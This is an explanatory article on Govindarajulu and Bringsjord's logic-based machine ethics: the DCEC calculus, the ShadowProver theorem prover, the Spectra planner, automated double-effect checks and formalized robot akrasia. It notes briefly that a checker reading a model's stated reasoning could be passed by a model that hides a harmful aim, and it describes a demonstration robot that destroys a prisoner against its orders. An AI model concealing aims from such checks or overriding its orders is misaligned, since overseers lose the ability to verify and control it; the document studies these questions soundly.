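# Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu's formal logic approach to engineering ethical machines

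## Govindarajulu's work and the logic behind it

Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu is a computer scientist who works on machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that act morally. He has done most of this work with Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and cognitive scientist, in the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. They write an ethical principle and the machine's beliefs and intentions in a formal logic. Before the machine takes an action, a theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs) must show that the action is permissible. This requires a logic that can express beliefs, intentions and obligations, and a program that can reason in it fast enough to be useful.

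### Games, robots and a doctorate

Govindarajulu held an International Fulbright Science and Technology scholarship and completed his doctorate in 2013 under Bringsjord. His thesis started from the fact that first-order logic, the standard logic of predicates and of "all" and "some", is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle, for every statement, whether it follows from given premises. Govindarajulu (2013), in *Uncomputable games*, proposed getting help from crowds by disguising proofs as games that anyone could play.

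In the Catabot Rescue Game, robotic caterpillars called catabots are locked in a room. In the simplest version, each catabot represents a clause such as "P3 or not P4", and each block on its body represents one of the alternatives. Two catabots can mate if one has a block and the other has its opposite, and their child inherits every block except that pair. This is the resolution rule in logic, by which P3 follows from "P3 or not P4" and "P4 or P3". Only a catabot with no blocks fits through the door. It represents a contradiction, so a player who gets one out has proved that the starting clauses cannot all be true.

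People did well at this. In 2016 Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, in *Crowdsourcing Theorem Proving via Natural Games*, reported on 44 computer-generated levels and about 15 early players. Four players finished every level. At least two of them had no training in logic, and one of those two found shorter proofs than the theorem prover Prover9 on all but one level. On level 7 the best human proof took four steps and Prover9's shortest took six. But Prover9's log lists its time on that level as 0.00 seconds, so the humans beat it only on proof length, and the levels used only four propositional variables. Govindarajulu left the full first-order games, and any new theorems they might yield, outside the scope of the thesis.

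He stayed at Rensselaer as a postdoctoral researcher and began working on robots. In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research was funding a project on moral competence in machines, led by Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University, with researchers from Rensselaer, Brown University and the Navy. Rensselaer was to develop the formal frameworks for moral reasoning. Bringsjord planned to run every decision through a very fast ethical check in a simple logic, and to start slower, deeper reasoning in a richer logic only when the check showed a need. Rensselaer illustrated the problem with a robot medic carrying urgent medication to a field hospital that comes across a Marine with a fractured femur. The robot must decide whether to stop. If it does, it may find that only traction will prevent a fatal bleed, and that traction will cause the Marine intense pain. The doctrine of double effect, which permits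 some harms as unintended side effects of a sufficiently greater good, addresses such questions, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord later automated a version of it.

After his doctorate, Govindarajulu also worked as a research scientist at Yahoo, according to *Selmer Bringsjord + Naveen Sundar G*, a page about a talk the two gave, from Rensselaer's performing arts centre, EMPAC. The 2016 paper on the games gives the same affiliation. His papers from 2017 to 2020 list Rensselaer again. He and Bringsjord wrote the entry "Artificial Intelligence" in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. The bibliography *Naveen Sundar G*, in the CSAuthors database, runs to 2023 and includes a paper from that year on a cognitive architecture for "AGI-level minds". It also lists a review on waterborne diseases, probably by someone else with the same name.

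One of the 2020 papers, *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, is not about logic. Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) looked for ways to reduce bias between groups in a network that someone else has already trained. Their simplest method makes many versions of the network by multiplying each weight by a random number close to 1, then keeps the most accurate version whose bias stays under a set limit. They also found that networks trained for accuracy from different random starting points differ much more in bias than in accuracy.

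### The owner of the knife

First-order logic has mature theorem provers, but it is hard to use for beliefs and duties, with "knows" as one more predicate, because it is extensional. In an extensional logic, replacing a name with another name for the same thing never makes a true statement false, whereas the same replacement can falsify a statement about what somebody knows. Logicians call contexts like the latter intensional, with an "s"; the word has no special connection with intending to do something.

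Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, show the damage in a five-line proof. In English, with *a* as some investigator, it runs:

1. Premise: *a* knows that whoever owns the knife is the killer.
2. Premise: *a* does not know that Moe is the killer.
3. Premise: Moe owns the knife (in symbols, Moe = owner(knife)).
4. By lines 1 and 3, *a* knows that Moe is the killer.
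5. Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other.

The premises can all be true, because an investigator can know that the knife's owner did it without yet knowing who the owner is. The error comes at line 4, where the ordinary rule for equality replaces "owner(knife)" with "Moe" inside the statement of what the investigator knows. The resulting contradiction is worse for a moral machine than a wrong conclusion about Moe, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, including that some terrible action is permissible.

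Bringsjord and Govindarajulu had already made a more ambitious case in *Given the Web, What is Intelligence, Really?* (2012). They argued that the systems then on the Web could not approach Descartes's conception of human-level intelligence without genuinely solving new problems, and that building a system with this ability requires a strong intensional logic. In the mathematical part of the paper, they tried increasingly complex ways of representing knowledge in a first-order language but repeatedly ran into inconsistency. They concluded that extensional systems can never capture the complexity of natural language.

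The step from unseen problems to intensional logic now looks doubtful, because large language models solve many problems they have not seen before, and nobody wrote an intensional logic into them. The point about representation has held up better, but it needs a qualification found in Govindarajulu's later papers. One can encode the whole proof system of an intensional logic in first-order logic and reason accurately there, though slowly. The direct encoding, which treats "knows" as an ordinary predicate, fails.

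Beliefs about oneself are a harder case. Suppose Moe believes that the police are looking for the owner of the knife, but has forgotten that the knife is his. He has a belief about a person who happens to be Moe, but he does not believe that *he himself* is wanted, so he will not run. Philosophers call the missing belief *de se*. Govindarajulu and his co-authors think a moral machine needs such beliefs to tell harm to itself from harm to others. They later referred readers to Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2013), in *Toward a Modern Geography of Minds, Machines, and Math*, for their account of these beliefs.

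### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Their answer is the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). It belongs to a family they call cognitive calculi, which are formal languages with operators for mental states and rules of inference for those operators. Konstantine Arkoudas and Bringsjord introduced the family in 2008.

The core of DCEC is the event calculus, an existing first-order logic for reasoning about change. A fluent is a condition that can hold at one time and not at another, such as "the Marine is bleeding". Events start and stop fluents, and the formula Holds(*f*, *t*) means that fluent *f* holds at time *t*. Every expression in DCEC has a sort, much as every value in a typed programming language has a type. The main sorts are agents, times, events, fluents, action types (applying traction, in the abstract) and actions (a particular medic applying traction). An action is a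 kind of event, so the calculus can express anything about actions that it can express about events.

To this core DCEC adds modal operators, symbols that apply to a whole statement.

| Operator | Form | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| **P** | **P**(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* perceives at *t* that φ |
| **K** | **K**(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* knows at *t* that φ |
| **B** | **B**(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* believes at *t* that φ |
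| **D** | **D**(*a*, *t*, Holds(*f*, *t′*)) | *a* desires at *t* that *f* hold at *t′* |
| **I** | **I**(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* intends at *t* that φ |
| **S** | **S**(*a*, *b*, *t*, φ) | *a* tells *b* at *t* that φ |
| **C** | **C**(*t*, φ) | it is common knowledge at *t* that φ |
| **O** | **O**(*a*, *t*, φ, happens(action(*a\**, α), *t′*)) | at *t*, if φ, *a* ought to do α at *t′* |

The star in the last row marks the agent's reference to itself as itself. The operators nest, so that for the robot medic one can write

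**B**(medic, *t*₁, **O**(medic, *t*₁, Holds(bleeding(marine), *t*₁), happens(action(medic\*, traction), *t*₂)))

In English, the formula reads, "The medic believes at *t*₁ that, if the Marine is bleeding at *t*₁, it ought itself to apply traction at *t*₂." The obligation has a separate slot for the circumstances because the simpler form used in standard deontic logic (the traditional logic of obligation), "it ought to be that φ," leads to well-known contradictions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord hold that the two-part form prevents them.

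The inference schemata, the rules for deriving one formula from others, determine what the operators do. One schema makes it common knowledge that an agent knows whatever it perceives, and a second makes it common knowledge that an agent believes whatever it knows. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (2017), which uses DCEC to describe what goes on in a room, has shortcut versions that derive knowledge directly from perception and belief directly from knowledge. DCEC also has the rule that whatever an agent knows is true, so perception in the logic never errs. Cameras do err, so the engineer has to decide, without help from the logic, which sensor readings to represent with the operator **P**. The RAIR Lab's *Automated Cognitive Planning and Plan Recognition* acknowledges that the step from sensory input to a declared fact can go wrong.

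The rule for testimony is more cautious. If *a* tells *b* that φ, then *b* comes to believe that *a* believes φ, but need not believe φ. Even this inference assumes that *a* is sincere.

The important schema for ethics turns obligations into intentions. It has three premises: the agent believes that the circumstances φ hold, it believes that it ought to do α in those circumstances, and it really ought to. The conclusion is that the agent intends to do α. For example, if the medic believes that the Marine is bleeding, and is right that it ought then to apply traction, it intends to apply traction. The rule produces no intention if the agent is mistaken about its duty.

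DCEC also idealizes belief. If an agent believes a set of statements, and φ follows from them by the rules of the calculus, the agent believes φ from then on. Knowledge works the same way, so anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows all their consequences. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord grant that normal humans are nothing like this, and defend the rule as a closer model of deliberate reasoners such as organizations. The rule also means that an agent with two contradictory beliefs believes everything, again including that any action is permissible. They do not discuss this problem there.

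Most logics of belief and intention explain their operators with possible worlds, so that an agent knows φ when φ is true in every way the world could be, given the agent's information. DCEC instead uses a proof-theoretic semantics, in which an operator's meaning lies in the rules for proving things with it. For **K**, these rules determine when one may derive a formula containing **K** and what one may derive from that formula. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say this approach makes the calculus easy to extend. One can add an operator by supplying suitable schemata, without working out a matching structure of worlds. Proofs also suit machine ethics because a person can check them line by line.

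Possible-worlds accounts are often criticized for making agents logically omniscient. This hardly counts in favor of DCEC as stated, since its agents also believe all the consequences of their beliefs. But in a cognitive calculus, omniscience comes from a rule that a designer can weaken or drop, whereas the standard possible-worlds account builds it into the definition of knowledge. The drawback of relying on rules is that there is no independent account of what the formulas are about against which to test the rules.

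### ShadowProver

A logic this expressive needs its own theorem prover, and Govindarajulu wrote one, ShadowProver. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) describe how it works on a small fragment of DCEC that has operators only for belief, obligation and goals. They wanted to use the decades of engineering in existing first-order provers, but rejected the two obvious ways to do so.

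One can treat the modal operators as ordinary predicates and use a first-order prover for everything. This is the fastest option, but it allows the contradiction about Moe. One can also describe the modal logic's entire proof system within first-order logic, so that the first-order prover in effect runs a program that simulates a modal prover. This is accurate, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote in 2017 that it could be "excruciatingly slow", and the 2019 paper calls it "inefficient". Neither source gives timings for the comparison.

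ShadowProver goes back and forth between the two kinds of reasoning:

1. Replace every modal formula, in the premises and in the goal, with a fresh atomic symbol that has no internal structure. This is the "shadow" of the formula, and identical formulas get identical shadows.
2. Give the result to a first-order prover. If it finds a proof, stop.
3. If not, go back to the original formulas and apply whatever modal schemata fit. Reason inside each modal context as well (inside John's beliefs, say) by running the same procedure there.
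4. If this has produced nothing new, report failure. Otherwise add the new formulas to the premises and return to step 1.

In an example from the 2019 paper, John believes he is happy and believes he is smiling, and the goal is to prove that he believes he is happy and smiling. Shadowing turns these three statements into unrelated atoms, A₁, A₂ and A₃, so no first-order prover can derive A₃ from A₁ and A₂. ShadowProver then reasons from the contents of John's beliefs. It derives the conjunction from "happy" and "smiling" and adds John's belief in the conjunction to the premises. On the next round, the shadow of the goal is among the shadowed premises, which completes the proof.

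The same procedure handles the knife example. It turns "*a* knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" into one atom and "*a* knows that Moe is the killer" into another. The equation Moe = owner(knife) remains, but neither atom contains a name to substitute, so the prover never derives line 4. If the investigator then learns that the knife is Moe's, the equation becomes part of what *a* knows. The substitution is then valid within *a*'s knowledge, and ShadowProver can conclude that *a* knows Moe is the killer.

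Govindarajulu and colleagues claim that shadowing gives speed without loss of consistency, and their examples make this plausible. In 2019 they had not yet proved it, and they listed as future work a proof that the algorithm is sound (it proves only what the rules allow) and complete (it proves everything the rules allow). They also had no comparative benchmarks, since no other reasoner handled DCEC, but they planned to isolate fragments for testing ShadowProver against provers for similar logics. The fragment in the paper leaves out *de se* beliefs, which the same paper lists among the requirements for a logic of ethics. Because of the undecidability that led Govindarajulu to his catabots, the first-order prover in step 2 may still run forever on a statement that has no proof, so in practice somebody has to set a time limit.

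### Planning with proofs

ShadowProver can check whether a statement follows from what an agent believes. To act, the agent also needs to find a sequence of steps that leads to its goal. Classical planners that follow STRIPS, an early and still influential format, describe the world as a list of simple facts and treat anything not on the list as false. Each action is defined by its preconditions, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. Govindarajulu's planner *Spectra* defines actions the same way but allows arbitrary first-order formulas in place of simple facts, so a user can state a constraint such as "no two blocks on the table have the same colour" without listing the blocks.

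Reasoning with such formulas takes a lot of computation, and Govindarajulu offered two ways to speed it up. Special-purpose code can take over parts of the formal reasoning, or the user can write down a familiar pattern as a template. In one template for nesting cups, if a small cup sits inside a large one and an empty middle-sized cup is available, the plan is to take the small cup out, put it in the middle-sized one, and put that in the large one. The planner checks that the template works in the case at hand before it outputs the plan.

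The RAIR Lab has since developed Spectra further. In *Spectra*, Rozek and Bringsjord (2024) present a version that works with any logic that has a suitable reasoner, such as ShadowProver. At each point in the search, the planner uses the reasoner to check whether the goal already follows from the current description and which actions have preconditions that follow from it. Every action in a finished plan comes with a proof that the agent can perform it.

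The new version does not assume that whatever the description omits is false, so it can plan when some facts are unknown. Suppose exactly one of two combinations opens a safe. After the agent has tried both, the reasoner can prove by cases that the safe is open, although nobody knows which combination opened it. A plan's goal can also concern what agents believe. In another example, three agents are in a room, and *a* wants *b* to learn a secret that *c* must not learn. Spectra finds two plans: *c* goes next door and *a* tells *b*, or *a* and *b* go next door and talk.

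These are small problems, and the search is still crude. It has no estimate of how far a situation is from the goal, so it extends the plan whose actions have the lowest total weight so far. If the initial description contains a contradiction, the planner treats every goal as already achieved. The lab gives ethical situations as one reason to plan in DCEC, but the fragment that Rozek and Bringsjord use for their demonstration cannot express an obligation, because it has operators only for belief, knowledge, perception, communication and common knowledge. It also does not distinguish between moments in time.

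## Automating the doctrine of double effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The harm can be as serious as a person's death, according to the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. For example, the doctrine can permit a doctor to give a dying patient strong pain relief that the doctor foresees may shorten the patient's life, but not to kill the patient in order to end the pain.

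In 2017 Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used DCEC to turn the doctrine into conditions that a program can check. They chose the doctrine partly because it seemed independent of the dispute over which ethical theory is right. In 2007 Hauser and colleagues had asked many people whether to act in a series of dilemmas, and the answers fitted the doctrine whatever the participants' ethical views and backgrounds. The doctrine also plays a central role in many legal systems, and criminal law generally considers what the accused intended. If people expect machines to settle dilemmas as humans do, and to justify the result, machines will need something like the doctrine.

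These reasons concern how people judge one another, and people may judge robots differently. In 2015, Malle and colleagues presented participants with a dilemma of this kind in which either a human or a robot made the decision. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants blamed the robot more than the human for letting four people die, but blamed the two about equally for acting. The doctrine permits a machine to act but never requires it to, so it does not help with blame for failing to act. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also remark in the same paper that Confucian ethics rejects the doctrine.

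Other researchers had formalized the doctrine earlier. Bentzen (2016), in *The Principle of Double Effect Applied to Ethical Dilemmas of Social Robots*, built a semantics from actions, causes, intentions and utilities, in which an action is permissible if a certain formula is true. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord called this an important first step but noted that no program implemented it. Berreby and colleagues (2015) and Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016) wrote programs that draw conclusions from facts and rules. Pereira and Saptawijaya decided whether a harm was a means by using counterfactuals, which Berreby and colleagues deliberately avoided. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord objected that both systems were extensional, and so could produce contradictions like the one about Moe and the knife when reasoning about beliefs and intentions.

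### The conditions

In the formal version, Γ is the machine's background knowledge, and Γ ⊢ φ means that φ can be proved from Γ. The formula σ describes the situation. A utility function μ gives each fluent a number at each moment, positive for good fluents and negative for bad ones. Agent *a* is considering action α at time *t*, and the check covers effects up to a horizon *H*. *Start* is the set of fluents the action starts, and *End* is the set it ends.

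| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| C1, F1 | The action is not forbidden | Γ ⊬ **O**(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬happens(action(*a*, α), *t*)) |
| C2, F2 | The net good exceeds a positive threshold γ | Γ ⊢ Σ [Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for *f* in *Start* − Σ μ(*f*, *y*) for *f* in *End*] > γ, with the outer sum over *y* from *t*+1 to *H* |
| C3a, F3a | The agent intends only the good effects (in F3a, at least one of them) | Γ ⊢ **I**(*a*, *t*, Holds(*g*, *y*)) for some good *g* in *Start*, or **I**(*a*, *t*, ¬Holds(*b*, *y*)) for some bad *b* in *End* |
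| C3b, F3b | The agent intends none of the bad effects | Γ ⊬ **I**(*a*, *t*, Holds(*b*, *y*)) for every bad *b* in *Start*, and Γ ⊬ **I**(*a*, *t*, ¬Holds(*g*, *y*)) for every good *g* in *End* |
| C4, F4 | The bad effects are not a means to the good ones | Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(*b*, *t*₁), Holds(*g*, *t*₂)) for every bad *b* and good *g*, plus three parallel formulas for fluents that do not hold |
| C5 | The agent would rather not be in the situation and have to act | None |

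The paper has a negation sign before **O** in F1, which this report omits. With the sign, the formula would reject any action that the machine can prove it has no duty to avoid, so the sign is surely a slip. According to a note on F3a, F2 must still hold if one removes all the good effects except the intended one, so an agent cannot excuse a harm by citing benefits it did not intend.

F1 and F3b require that no proof exist. An action passes F1 unless the machine can prove that it ought to refrain, so a prohibition that nobody wrote down does not count. The engineer must also decide whether an action passes when the prover reaches its time limit. One advantage is that if Γ contains a contradiction, the check blocks every action, because the machine can prove that each one is forbidden.

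C5 concerns what the agent would prefer if things were different. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord gave it no formula, leaving such reasoning, which they considered computationally hard, for later work. They described C5 as requiring that the action be unavoidable, and thought earlier rigorous treatments had overlooked it. F1 to F4 do not compare the action with its alternatives, so a machine that could stop a runaway trolley by pulling the brake could still get approval for steering it into a bystander.

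### What counts as a means

The event calculus cannot express that one effect is a means to another, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord added the operator ▷. To test whether a harm is a means to a good, one lists the entities involved in the harm, deletes every formula that mentions any of them from the set of formulas Γ, and checks whether the good still comes about. If it does, the harm was a side effect. When somebody throws a stone at a window, deleting the stone leaves the window whole, so the throw was a means to breaking it. Deleting formulas can lead to a new conclusion, such as the window staying whole, because in the event calculus nothing changes unless an event changes it.

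The formula in the paper does not match this description. Let ⊙(*f*) be the names that occur in fluent *f*, and ⊗(Γ, θ) the formulas in Γ that contain none of the names in θ. Then *f* at *t*₁ is a means to *g* at a later time *t*₂ if, given that both hold,

Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(*f*)) ⊢ ¬Holds(*g*, *t*₂)

But ⊗(Γ, ⊙(*f*)) is already what remains after the deletion, so subtracting it from Γ leaves only the formulas that do mention the entities. Dropping "Γ −" gives the test the prose describes. The version Govindarajulu and Bringsjord published in the proceedings of IJCAI, an AI conference, appears to have the same formula.

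Deleting the whole person, and not only the death, helps with the problem of closeness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among the criticisms of the doctrine. Someone who pushes a bystander in front of a trolley might say that they needed only the bystander's body to stop it, and that the death was an unwelcome side effect. This excuse fails against ▷, which removes the body along with the death.

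Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition of a means is "far from perfect", and give the example of hitting a window with a bat. The window is involved in both the blow and the breakage, so the test deletes the window too. The test correctly classifies the blow as a means, but for the poor reason that a missing window cannot break.

In other cases the verdict itself can be wrong. The robot medic has to cause a Marine pain while treating a fatal bleed. If the engineer records the benefit as a good fluent, stable(marine), nothing makes that fluent true once the test has deleted every formula that mentions the Marine, so the pain counts as a means and F4 forbids the treatment. If the engineer instead records the benefit as the absence of dead(marine), nothing remains after the deletion to make the Marine die, and the treatment passes. The verdict should not depend on this choice,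 since the doctrine is about intention and causation.

A more direct account of causes might avoid the problem. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) formalizes Kant's rule that one should act only on principles that could be universal laws. It uses defeasible causal laws, which hold unless something interferes, to express whether an action is effective for its purpose. The paper is about Kant, not double effect, but laws of this kind could let ▷ trace the causal route from a harm to a good without deleting anyone.

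### Two trolleys

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their conditions on two of the trolley problems used by Hauser and colleagues. A trolley is running along track 1 toward two people, P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5, who cannot escape in time. In the first scenario, the machine can switch the trolley at position 3 onto track 2, where it would kill P3. In the second, there is no switch, but the machine can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3, which would stop the trolley and kill P3. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5.

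Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote an obligation to save P1 and P2 into the background knowledge by hand. The machine knows what situation it is in and believes that it has this obligation, so it intends that neither person die. Nothing in Γ proves that it intends P3's death, even when it pushes, and both actions pass F1, F3a and F3b. Switching also passes F4, because without P3 the trolley would still run harmlessly down track 2 and P1 and P2 would survive. Pushing fails only F4, because P1 and P2 would die if P3 were not there to stop the trolley.

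| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

The other proofs, of F1, F3a and F3b, took 0.57 seconds for both scenarios combined, for a total of about 4.2 seconds. The scenarios are very small, and everything in them is certain. The formalization cannot handle uncertain events, such as a switch that might jam.

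It is hard to see how switching passed F2 as printed. The formula counts only fluents that the action starts or ends. P3's death contributes −1 at every moment up to the horizon. P1 and P2 were not dead beforehand, so saving them ends no fluent, and the sum omits their prevented deaths. The total is −(*H* − *t*), which is below 0.5, so both actions should fail. F3a has the same defect. No fluent in these scenarios has positive utility and the action ends no bad one, so there is no good effect for the machine to intend.

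Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not say how they dealt with this, but they probably compared the outcomes with and without the action, since they simulated both for each scenario and used the results for F2. Two people die if the machine does nothing and one dies if it acts, a gain of 1, which exceeds 0.5. This calculation is sensible, but it differs from the printed formula. It also requires the action to save only one more life than it takes, which is a low bar for a doctrine that is supposed to require benefits that outweigh the harm "by a significant amount".

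The trolley runs are also a weak argument for intensional logic. Only F4 distinguishes the two scenarios, and its test of means uses no operator for belief or intention. The extensional systems of Berreby and colleagues or Pereira and Saptawijaya could in principle make the same distinction. A better demonstration would be a dilemma in which the verdict depends on what somebody knows.

Some philosophers find double effect too strict. In 2007 Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect, which allows an action that uses harm as a means as long as the agent does not explicitly intend the harm. She wanted to account for cases in which most philosophers and most participants in experiments approve of such an action. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that their version "subsumes" triple effect through C4, but give no details. If they mean that dropping C4 yields triple effect, the result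 is far too permissive, because pushing P3 satisfies every other formula.

### Checking someone else's machine

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also wanted to use their conditions as a layer for checking systems that other people had built by other methods, including neural networks. This check requires information about the system's intentions as well as its utilities and actions. Suppose two self-driving cars each have to hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. If one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can, only the other complies with the doctrine, even if the two have the same utilities and options. Intentions also can't be reliably inferred from utilities. Most people would put a high value on winning a million dollars, but they do not intend to win it, because they know they probably can't. Govindarajulu and his co-authors later suggested that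 a full formalization would also need conditions on the agent's emotions.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require, at minimum, that a checker be able to establish at any time what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. They call this the gray box requirement. A classical planner's intentions are easy to establish because its goal is explicit. For such planners, they suggest counting one effect as a means to another if the first is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action produces the second. This definition is too broad, because in a plan that covers two unrelated errands, anything needed for the first errand would count as a means to the result of the second. For systems that only maximize a reward, they propose adding explicit goals and breaking each state into separate variables so that one can tell good effects from bad.

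Govindarajulu and Bringsjord regard a complete black box, which takes in observations and puts out actions, as impossible to verify. They also considered a system that states its intentions in language, and objected that the checker would then be relying on the system's honesty. The same objection applies to inferring intentions from the reasoning that many large language models write out before they act, since that reasoning is also an output of the model. F3b makes this problem worse. If the reasoning never mentions a harmful aim and the checker has no other evidence of one, Γ does not prove that the model has it, and the model passes.

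One can also give a language model the doctrine in ordinary prose. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent" with an article on double effect. The article rules out intending harm "as a means or an end" but says foreseen side effects may be permissible. This approach doesn't require defining fluents or utilities, and unlike F3b, it counts harm used as a means as intended harm. But the article doesn't specify what a means is or how much good is enough, and a model following it produces no proof that a person could check.

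Even in a machine built in logic from the start, a proof is only as reliable as the specification it depends on. In the paper by Nallur and colleagues, Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, gives the example of a smart home. The home should turn on the lights during an evacuation at night, but it may treat the electricity they consume as a harm. Dennis argues that an engineer therefore has to specify either that the consumption is unintentional or that it is not harmful. If the engineer gets this wrong, the home will leave the lights off even though its reasoning is flawless.

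Under the 2017 formulas, declaring the consumption unintentional might not help. If Γ records that the lights run on electricity, then without the formulas that mention electricity, it no longer follows that the lights are on. The consumption then counts as a means to the evacuation and fails F4, even if the home does not intend it. The engineer would have to stop treating the consumption as harmful, at least in emergencies. The code for *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) develops the example further with a smart-home reasoner that uses the principle of double effect.

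Dennis also doubts that anyone has a philosophically satisfactory account of what it means for a machine to intend an outcome, or to foresee one without intending it. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu do not answer either point directly. They join Nallur and Dennis in calling testing, consultation with the people affected, and monitoring after deployment "currently essential". They look forward to a time when only formally verified AI systems are allowed to take actions with ethical impact, but verification against Γ would not catch a mistake in Γ.

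### Self-sacrifice

The 2017 conditions forbid self-sacrifice as a means of saving others, which people tend to admire. Suppose the machine in the second trolley scenario can throw itself onto the track instead of pushing P3. If one deletes the machine from Γ, the trolley kills P1 and P2. The machine's destruction is therefore a means to saving them, and F4 forbids the leap as it forbids the push.

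Govindarajulu and colleagues dealt with self-sacrifice in a version called DDE\*, developed with Rikhiya Ghosh and published in 2019. It adds an exception to C4 that allows a bad effect to serve as a means if the agent knows that the bad effects are confined to itself. The exception permits self-sacrifice without requiring it. It would not cover a robot medic that destroys itself to save one Marine if doing so leaves others untreated, because the harm is then not confined to the medic.

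The knowledge has to be *de se*. A machine that is unit 7 might learn from a camera feed that stopping the trolley will destroy unit 7 and harm nobody else, without realizing that it is unit 7. As far as it can tell, it would be sacrificing another robot, which C4 is meant to prevent. A machine that mistakes unit 8 for itself does not qualify either, because in DCEC an agent can only know what is true.

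DDE\* also restates C1 and C2 as beliefs, so the agent must believe that the action is not forbidden and that its net good exceeds γ. This responds to a weakness that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had admitted in 2017. The check as a whole was then outside the language of DCEC, so an action could comply with the doctrine without the agent being able to know that it did. But the change removes an earlier protection, under which a contradiction in Γ blocked every action. Under DDE\*, an agent with contradictory beliefs believes everything, so it meets C1 and C2 for any action, and only the remaining conditions can stop it.

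## Weakness of will, self-knowledge and virtue in robots

The double-effect check is useful only if the machine abides by the result. People often judge that an action is wrong and take it anyway, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014) asked whether a robot could fail this way. Relying on Bringsjord's earlier arguments that robots cannot be persons, they answered that a robot cannot suffer from real akrasia. But they thought a poorly engineered one could have a purely "intellectual" version. They worried about military robots, such as one that knows it ought not to execute prisoners but executes them in revenge.

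### A robot that takes revenge

Daniel Thero, a co-author of the paper, argued in a 2006 book that there are two kinds of akrasia, and he restates the distinction in *Two Varieties of Akrasia* (2024). In Greek akrasia, desire disturbs the agent's beliefs, so that the wrong action seems acceptable for a moment. In Augustinian akrasia, the agent still believes the action is wrong but does it through a failure of will. Augustine of Hippo wrote that in his youth he helped steal a load of pears from a neighbor's tree, and that he delighted in the theft because it was wicked.

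The 2014 definition follows Augustine. Let *X* be the statement that robot *r* takes a forbidden action at time *t*ₓ, and *Y* the statement that it takes an obligatory action at time *t*ᵧ. Γ, the background knowledge, includes the contents of all the robot's software modules. With the notation slightly simplified, the conditions are:

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | The robot believes it ought to do *Y* | **B**(*r*, now, **O**(*r\**, *t*ᵧ, φ, *Y*)) |
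| D2 | It desires to do *X* | **D**(*r*, now, *X*) |
| D3 | Doing *X* rules out doing *Y* | *X* → ¬*Y* |
| D4 | It knows this | **K**(*r*, now, *X* → ¬*Y*) |
| D5 | The desire overrides the belief | **I**(*r*, *t*ₓ, *X*) ∧ ¬**I**(*r*, *t*ₓ, *Y*) |
| D6 | It does *X* | *X* |
| D7 | It does *X* because of the desire | Γ with D2 ⊢ *X*, and Γ without D2 ⊬ *X* |
| D8 | Later, it believes it ought to have done *Y* | **B**(*r*, later, **O**(*r\**, *t*ᵧ, φ, *Y*)) |

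Bringsjord and his co-authors called D5 "humbling" and despaired of capturing in logic the surge of emotion that usually comes with the moment of defeat in humans. Their formula includes only an intention to do *X* and no intention to do *Y*. D8 represents regret. Thero's 2024 definitions omit regret because they cover only what happens up to the moment of action, though Thero notes the argument for including it, which is that an agent without regret may be vicious rather than weak.

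The definition fits badly with the rest of DCEC. If a robot rightly believes, when the time comes, that it ought to do *Y*, the schema that turns obligations into intentions makes it intend *Y*, which contradicts D5. Another schema implies that an agent that intends an action perceives that action happen, and in DCEC whatever an agent perceives is true. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, acknowledge that this schema does not account for agents who fail to carry out their intentions. So a robot that correctly recognizes its duty always does it, unless its knowledge base contains a contradiction. The eight conditions therefore describe a robot that is either mistaken about its duty or inconsistent, which is not much like Augustine stealing the pears.

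Lecture slides by Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, reproduce the definition and the demonstration that went with it. In the demonstration, a small humanoid Nao robot called Robert has a lasting desire to destroy sparkbots, enemy machines that have knocked it over in the past. Its orders are to detain any sparkbot it finds. In the first sequence, Robert catches a sparkbot and proves that it ought not to destroy the prisoner, but then destroys it. In the second, ethical reasoning connected to the robot's operating system controls its actions, and Robert resists the desire. According to the RAIR Lab, this requires reasoning about what would have been true, as in "If I had hurt this prisoner, I would have been committing an akratic action." An early version of ShadowProver did the reasoning.

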